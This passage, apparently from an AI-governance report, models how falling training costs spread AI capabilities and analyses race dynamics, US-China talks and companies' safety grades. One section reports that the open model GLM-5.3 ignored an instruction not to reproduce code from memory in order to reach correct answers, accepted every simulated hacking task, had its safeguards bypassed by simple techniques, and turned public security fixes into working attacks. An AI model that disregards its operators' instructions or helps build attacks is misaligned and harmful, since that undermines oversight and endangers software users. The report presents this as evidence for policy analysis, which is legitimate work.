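*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. It also cites estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled roughly every two years, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about 3.6-fold each year.

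Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a program to recognise 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of just over threefold a year.

Suppose that a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. Somebody with a budget of *B* dollars can afford it after

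years = log(1,000,000,000 / *B*) / log(*g*)

The budgets in this table are invented.

| Who, and with what budget | Cost falls 1.4-fold a year | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state, $100 million | 6.8 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| A medium-sized firm, $10 million | 13.7 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| A criminal group, $1 million | 20.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
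| One person, $10,000 | 34.2 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

The slowest rate is roughly what cheaper chips would achieve without better methods. Epoch AI's reviewer gives tenfold as a best guess for better methods alone. At threefold a year, the $1 billion system would cost about $70 after fifteen years. That price is implausible, which is a good reason not to extend the rate that far.

Large training runs need skilled engineers as well as computing power. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, so followers have to rediscover those methods or hire people who know them. Costs may also fall more slowly for poorer actors if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many improvements help mainly in very large training runs.

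### Who reaches new capabilities first

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone reach a higher level on the same budget. In the threefold example, a small state can train the original system for $100 million after about two years. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion can train a system that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

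Leading companies have raised their training budgets, from at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4. They are therefore likely to encounter most new dangers first, and can warn governments and prepare defences before other developers catch up. But they can do this only if they notice the dangers, and without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what its model can do only after the public has it.

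Some specialised models take relatively little computing power to train. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Small groups might therefore be the first to build a dangerous specialised model, especially in biology.

Leaders lose their advantage as they approach a ceiling beyond which better performance makes little practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which leaves little room for anyone to get ahead. A cap on training runs would create an artificial ceiling, so a ban could leave many developers just below the forbidden level, as Ord fears. If AI arrives late only because it is hard to build, the leaders can keep improving their systems, though perhaps slowly.

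### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models without paying for the original training. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore a fairly direct measure of how quickly capability spreads.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. On its broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all of their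 strongest closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

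Later results don't show a steady trend. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, the next prominent Chinese model, was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December the best open model on a general index matched a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open model was 177 days behind.

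A stable lag weakens the argument that late AI is dangerous because more people can build it. If followers are always six months behind, the leaders have a six-month head start whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2038. A later date puts more actors near the frontier only if the lag shrinks or if progress slows so much that six months makes little difference to capability. Progress may slow that much if AI is late because it is hard to build. The short lag depends on wealthy companies giving their models away. If they stopped, everyone else would have to pay to develop their own.

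Running a model of given ability is getting cheaper too. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. The closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months after it, cost $0.28. The costs fell by factors of about 2.5 and 45, but they are based on different companies' list prices, so they don't give reliable yearly rates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that matters more for individuals, which is that a model small enough for a consumer graphics card matches frontier performance within a year or less.

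### Why the number of actors matters

If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3 percent with 3 actors, 10 percent with 10 and 63 percent with 100. To keep the total at 3 percent with 100 actors, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.03 percent.

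Real developers' risks aren't independent, because many developers train their models in similar ways and may share the same mistakes. Suppose the usual method is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2 percent risk for each developer who uses it. The average *p* is still 1 percent, but the total risk for 100 developers is 43 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would be if their risks were independent. In the extreme case, there is a 1 percent chance that the method has a flaw that is fatal whoever uses it, and the total risk stays at 1 percent however many developers there are.

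Actors also respond to one another. A survivable accident at one company might make the rest more careful, and a developer with safe and very powerful AI might prevent others from building anything dangerous. Either would make the formula too pessimistic. The formula would be too optimistic if newcomers were more careless than the leaders, or if competition made everyone less careful.

Having more actors can be dangerous even when all of them mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the member most optimistic about it effectively decides for the group. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model is such an action, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

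Suppose publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value separately, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. If the five agreed to follow the majority, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

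More time could also help developers judge more accurately. If it halved their typical error, the chance of this mistake with twenty developers would be 37 percent, compared with 58 percent for five developers with the original error. So longer timelines can quadruple the number of developers and still make this mistake less likely, provided that people use the time to learn what is dangerous.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

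A limit on training runs is easiest to enforce while dangerous AI takes so much computing power that only a few companies could build it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations to train today and an agreement bans runs above 10^26. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a legal run would be large enough to produce that capability after about two years.

The governments could lower the cap threefold each year to keep up. After six years, the cap would be about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly the size of GPT-3's training run. Such a run cost millions of dollars in 2020 but would cost far less by then. Inspectors would have to look for training runs that thousands of companies and universities could afford.

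Pilz and colleagues similarly conclude that a voluntary pause by developers probably works only while few of them can build the dangerous model. They say a long pause may require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and even that may not completely stop the ability to build the model from spreading.

Large computing clusters would still be worth monitoring. The most capable models are likely to be trained on them, and computing power also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. A criminal group that could barely afford to train a model couldn't run millions of copies of it.

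Restrictions can also slow followers down for a while. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and reports that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to the chips. American developers have meanwhile made their models harder to distil. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. This is an early press estimate, but it illustrates how the lag depends on policy as well as on the falling cost of training.

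### Defences against misuse and loss of control

Wider access creates two dangers. One is misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. The other is loss of control, where the AI acts against the wishes of the people running it, who may have intended no harm.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives small examples of how an open model could be misused and how it could be hard to control. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated hacking scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A criminal would welcome the lack of refusals but might also have trouble controlling the model. Both results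 are far less serious than extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

The usual reply to worries about misuse is that defences spread too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after the model appeared. The early access gave software makers a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

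The head start lasted about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Irregular's tests and Epoch AI's index also rank GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for hacking.

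Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't reached users, so attackers could use them to locate the flaws. A few months' lead over attackers is much more useful to organisations that can install fixes within days.

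Forethought weakly expects the wider spread of AI to do more good than harm. Governments could use AI to make better decisions, and people would have more experience with it before takeoff. AI might help more people develop biological weapons, but it might also strengthen defences against them. This judgement is about models roughly as capable as the frontier models of January 2026, so it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if more actors could build far stronger systems.

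Two of the note's contributors also estimated the chance of a catastrophe other than AI takeover over roughly the next century, mainly from war or biological weapons. They included disasters short of extinction that would permanently make the future worse. If full automation of AI research arrives in 2027, their estimates are 3 and 1.5 percent. If it arrives in 2045, they are 5 and 4.5 percent, partly because more people would have had more years to make such a weapon. They describe these numbers as guesses.

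Pilz and colleagues think defence will be easier against some dangers than others. Leaders in AI have the largest advantage over individuals and the smallest over rival states. In biology, even a much better model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped design. Governments can also control physical materials, for instance by requiring companies to screen DNA orders, which helps no matter how many people have the model.

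Stronger AI is less useful as a defence against loss of control, because the leaders may not be able to control their own models either. The leaders might all agree not to build a model they could not control. Falling costs would then allow more and more others to build one anyway, beginning with a small state after about two years in the threefold example. The number of capable actors therefore matters most when the leaders hold back, because otherwise the leaders will probably build the uncontrollable model first.

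## Races with more contenders and smaller leads

Leading developers can refuse to build a dangerous system only while they stay ahead. A lead is the time by which the most advanced developer or country is ahead of its closest rival, and the leader can use that time for safety work. A company with an eight-month lead can stop for six months to test its newest model and fix any problems it finds, and still finish first. If its lead were two weeks, it would have to skip most of those tests or risk coming second.

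*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would take time and resources away from alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If leads shrink over time, later developers might take fewer precautions than today's developers, even if they care just as much about safety.

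### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race as a game between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

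Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the strongest is ahead of the next by Δ. To win, the second team has to set its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader has to choose a level at which the second team gains nothing by undercutting it. The highest such level, up to a maximum of 1, is

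*s* = Δ / *e*

With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Adding teams shrinks the lead, because the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). This table uses the model's formulas with full enmity and μ = 4.

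| Number of teams | Average lead | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

Reducing enmity can help about as much as removing competitors. When everyone knows everything, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 45 to 27 percent, while cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers it to 23 percent.

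Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. They thought developers in 2013 were close to such ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 are probably closer to the last column because they can test one another's released models, although they don't see what their rivals keep for internal use.

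Adding teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks while strong ones can be careful, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. The effect depends on capability mattering a lot and on teams not knowing their rivals' capability, which is hard to arrange when they sell competing products.

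The model is also deliberately simple. Each team chooses its safety level once, precautions always slow a team down, and teams don't learn from their rivals or negotiate with them.

### When a country would rather not race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries a choice between racing and a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so *W* measures how much it loses by coming second. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 for a moratorium. If both countries pause, the frontrunner's chance of eventually winning is

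*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology.

Suppose that, under these payoffs, racing guarantees victory over a rival that pauses but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A country whose chance of winning under a mutual pause is *p* then gains by racing only if (1 − *p*)*W* is more than 0.15. For two evenly matched countries, *W* has to be above 0.3. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance would never gain, since *W* can't exceed 1, but its rival would gain whenever *W* is above about 0.17. A large lead can therefore make the leader willing to pause while leaving the follower with a strong reason to race.

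Uncertainty about how the technology will develop can make a frontrunner more willing to race. If Δ equals σ, the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning and would race if *W* were above 0.56. If the uncertainty doubles, its chance falls to 62 percent and the threshold to 0.40. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, uncertainty about who is ahead makes everyone more careful.

Countries may also race because each thinks it would build AI more safely than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a problem of this kind the Saviour's Trap. If each country puts its own risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and its rival's at 30, each would rather cut corners until its own risk reached 29 percent than let the other win, even if it didn't care who held power afterwards. If both do this, the risk is 29 percent whoever wins, when more patience could have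 kept it at 10. The original version assumes that the players hold different beliefs, but a preliminary extension suggests that the trap can also arise when rational players invest different amounts in safety research.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

A leader's rivals learn from its work as well as doing their own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower to the takeoff model described earlier, with

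follower's speed = *a* + δ × gap

where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The second term is diffusion, through which the follower picks up a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because less is left to learn. If the leader stops, the follower needs

ln(1 + δ × gap / *a*) / δ

months to catch up, which is always longer than the original lead if there is any diffusion. Gan's follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the lead is four to eight months and the catch-up time roughly a year. To fit them, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share directly.

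In this model, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent if the leader spends the full 12 months on safety research before restarting. A longer lead would lower it further. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at American companies, would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3 months.

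If the leader moves at a steady speed, the gap settles at the size where the follower keeps pace, so time alone doesn't reduce the lead to zero. The table uses the constant-speed version of Gan's equations, with diffusion closing about 13 percent of the gap each month.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Lead once the gap settles | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
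| 20% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 80% | 1.5 months | 1.7 months |

A follower that relies on diffusion can stay six months behind for decades. Its lag shrinks only if its own research speeds up relative to the leader's or if it gets better at copying. For China, the most likely cause of faster research is a supply of advanced chips that the United States doesn't control.

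### China's chips and other reasons leads might shrink

The American lead seems to be larger in chips than in models. In 2025, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which it translated into a lead of one or two years. The Chinese open-weight models discussed above were roughly three to seven months behind on most measures. Diffusion can explain the difference. According to the post, most advances by one country quickly reach the other, sometimes through theft.

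According to the post, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it hopes to keep the gap in models manageable and to move ahead in applications such as factories and drones. The post's own guess is that China will solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. He also said that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has a political interest in saying that American policy works, but his view fits the post's forecast.

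If China does catch up in the mid-2030s, delaying advanced AI from 2028 to 2030 would probably change little, because China would still be short of chips. Delaying it to 2038 could turn a race with a clear leader into a race between near equals.

American policy could make that date earlier or later. The post cites a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if it allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. The usual argument for selling is that China will make its own chips if America doesn't supply them. President Trump made this argument at a November press conference, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but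 offers few results* (2026) reports. The post argues that China will develop its own chips either way, because it doesn't want to depend on foreign suppliers. On that view, export controls widen the present gap without making it close sooner.

Falling costs may also bring new companies and smaller states into the race. Governments could develop AI themselves or take closer control of their countries' companies. Their involvement might reduce the number of teams, if a government merged several companies into one project, but it would probably increase enmity between teams. Bessent has already described American companies' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

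But the race was already crowded in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing closely, with several Chinese developers not far behind, and Bostrom put current leads at a few months. A four-month lead can shrink by at most four months, while a delay in AI's arrival could add years of preparation. The lost months would come late in takeoff, when time is probably more valuable. Even if each were as valuable as ten months now, losing the whole lead would offset only 40 months of preparation, less than a five-year delay provides.

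### Domestic rules that make the world less safe

Small leads also make it harder to regulate AI in one country. Gan tests several rules that apply only to the leader. The follower keeps racing and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. For the middle columns, Gan assumes that danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff, for instance because the winner can stop the other's programme. For the last column, he assumes that both countries complete their takeoffs.

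| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
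| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower, both policies raise the global risk, because most of the delay they cause comes near the end of takeoff. The follower then has time to nearly catch up, and both countries operate extremely dangerous systems at once. Compute floors spread the delay out more, and the leader also learns more about safety along the way.

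This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's preferred option, a limit on risk. Gan's ceiling stays in place, whereas the project suggests speeding up again if China came close, which might avoid part of the harm. The result also depends heavily on what happens when one country finishes. If both countries continue to the end, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the older-models rule helps slightly, but the risk is very high in either case.

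A leader that slows down too much can lose its lead. In Gan's scenario, it has to put at least 0.85 percent of its computing power into capability research to finish first. This threshold is low because the follower's research is weak, and it would be much higher if China had as many chips as the United States. At exactly 0.85 percent, the follower would catch up just as the leader finished, in month 47, and most of the global risk would come from the follower.

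### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If advanced AI arrives later, rivals also have more time to reach an agreement. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

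Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. On 20 November, Trump announced, without giving details, that they would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He had been reluctant to add any in September.

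None of these commitments limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre. Competition also continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The talks also depend heavily on the two men's relationship. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while both of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office.

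Still, the two governments moved from an incident channel to a promise of shared rules in about two months. In ten more years, they might build the inspections that a serious agreement needs, or leaders who refuse to talk might take power. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also recommends that a public-private consortium build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. Meanwhile, IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and bargaining power. The recent chip dispute suggests that the controls and the dialogue can hinder each other.

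### How long a mutual pause could last

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position, and both can keep working on safety. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the global risk from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger. If both countries resume after the pause and continue until they finish, the risk is still 79 percent.

But either country could cheat. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, although the visible gap between the two countries wouldn't have changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other side has to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

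Gan works out whether the countries would accept enough monitoring, using an invented set of payoffs:

- Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring.
- A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time.
- Each gets 1.0 if both race.
- A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6.

If monitoring catches cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching it in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. This is weak security, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

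Keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept monitoring costs above that. Under Gan's cost assumptions, monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race.

| What changes | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
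|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to keep it going. With cheaper monitoring, the 31.8-month figure marks the point after which a country that cheated could not catch up before Gan's proposed 36-month pause ended, rather than the date when cooperation would break down.

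The payoffs and the calibration are assumptions, and Gan says the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The dates are also quite sensitive to these assumptions. When Gan replaces the invented catastrophe risks with those of the takeoff scenario, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. The model also treats a country as beaten once its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in the main scenario, the leader would still finish first even if the follower cheated from the beginning and the leader waited the full 36 months to restart.

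The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Every extra chip helps a secret programme, so monitoring must keep improving during a long pause if chip production continues. Plan A has a five-year pause and lets chips accumulate, so it would need either much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes or other safeguards. Ord's restrictions on chipmaking equipment might stop computing power from growing during the pause, in which case the catch-up time would stop shrinking.

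A later start could make an agreement easier or harder, depending on whether inspection methods improve faster than China's chip industry. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up when the pause begins. Under Gan's formulas, halving the cost of monitoring would then make cooperation supportable for about five months. Getting back to 18 months would require cutting the cost by about three-quarters.

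## Whether later leaders would care less about safety

In the race models above, every developer fears a catastrophe equally. Real developers differ, and one argument for speed in the 2023 debate was that the leading companies took safety unusually seriously. If it was partly luck that such companies were ahead, later leaders will probably care less, since companies rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with safety.

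Luck may not fully explain why current AI leaders care about safety. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he entered the field in 2014, convinced that AI would transform medicine, and was working on its risks by 2016. Anyone who expected very powerful AI that early had reason both to build it and to fear it. Now that AI is an obvious way to make money, people can enter the business without having thought about catastrophe.

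Amodei also thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse but doubts that careful management can make it small. If thezvi is right, a change of leader matters less, because today's leaders would be very dangerous too.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one of today's leaders builds advanced AI first and 30 percent if anyone else does. Each year, there is a 15 percent chance that today's leaders lose the lead for good. If AI arrives after *t* years, the risk in percent is

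30 − 10 × 0.85^*t*

The risk of catastrophe is 22.8 percent after two years and 28 percent after ten, so the eight extra years add about 5 points. However long the wait, a change of leader can't add more than 10 points, which is the gap between the two groups' risks. If people used the eight years to cut both groups' risk by a fifth, the ten-year figure would fall to 22.4 percent.

### Three ways the lead could pass to others

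The first reason the leaders might change is ordinary turnover among companies. Nokia was the largest maker of mobile phones when Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and within seven years it had sold its phone business. Forethought thinks other companies may well have overtaken today's leading AI developers by 2035.

But a new leader isn't always less careful. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner into service in 1952, and investigators traced two crashes in 1954 to metal fatigue. Boeing, which soon took over the market, could learn from those findings. In AI, the most important change of leader so far has been from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. Anthropic also gets better safety grades than OpenAI.

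Governments or their armed forces could also take over AI development. Forethought expects government control to become more likely as timelines lengthen, and thinks the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead if full automation of AI research came in 2045. But much of its worry about a Chinese lead concerns who would hold power afterwards, rather than whether China would lose control of its AI.

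The American government's record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI promised to supply the military with AI "without ideological constraints". A government that chooses suppliers this way rewards the less scrupulous ones. Yet the government also made Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking ability. It asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", but by November he was promising joint guardrails with China. It is very hard to guess how cautious a government will be in 2035.

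The third route is selection, in which careful developers stop voluntarily and leave careless ones to finish. Suppose five developers, two of them careful, are equally likely to finish first. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful one does and 40 percent if one of the other three does, so the overall risk is 28 percent. If the careful two stop for good, it rises to 40 percent, unless their example persuades the others to be safer. For the overall risk not to rise, the other three would have to reduce their own risk to 28 percent.

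A short pause doesn't necessarily take a developer out of the race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Claude came out and won a huge audience. Anthropic lost a market by waiting, but it still became one of the leading developers later.

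Selection can also happen inside a company, when its most worried employees leave. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation helped bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Coxon's departure may therefore have done some good, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer worried researcher.

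### How experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers some evidence that today's leaders are unusually careful. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protections. This table compares the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

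| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade for existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | F |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F |

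In 2026 the top three averaged 2.3 and the other six averaged 0.75, so a successor picked at random from this list would probably be less careful. The gap is smaller in existential safety, the category closest to this report's definition of catastrophe. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for controlling far more capable AI. Those companies still scored above the rest because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more.

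The grades partly measure openness. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and the institute admits it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also can't check most of what companies claim. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, said the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Grades can also change quickly. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back within a year.

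Still, the large fall at xAI is hard to attribute to noise. Reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and its published danger thresholds aren't tied to any decision to release a model. Meta moved the other way and has begun to address loss of control in its safety framework, although the framework gives Meta's board no power over releases.

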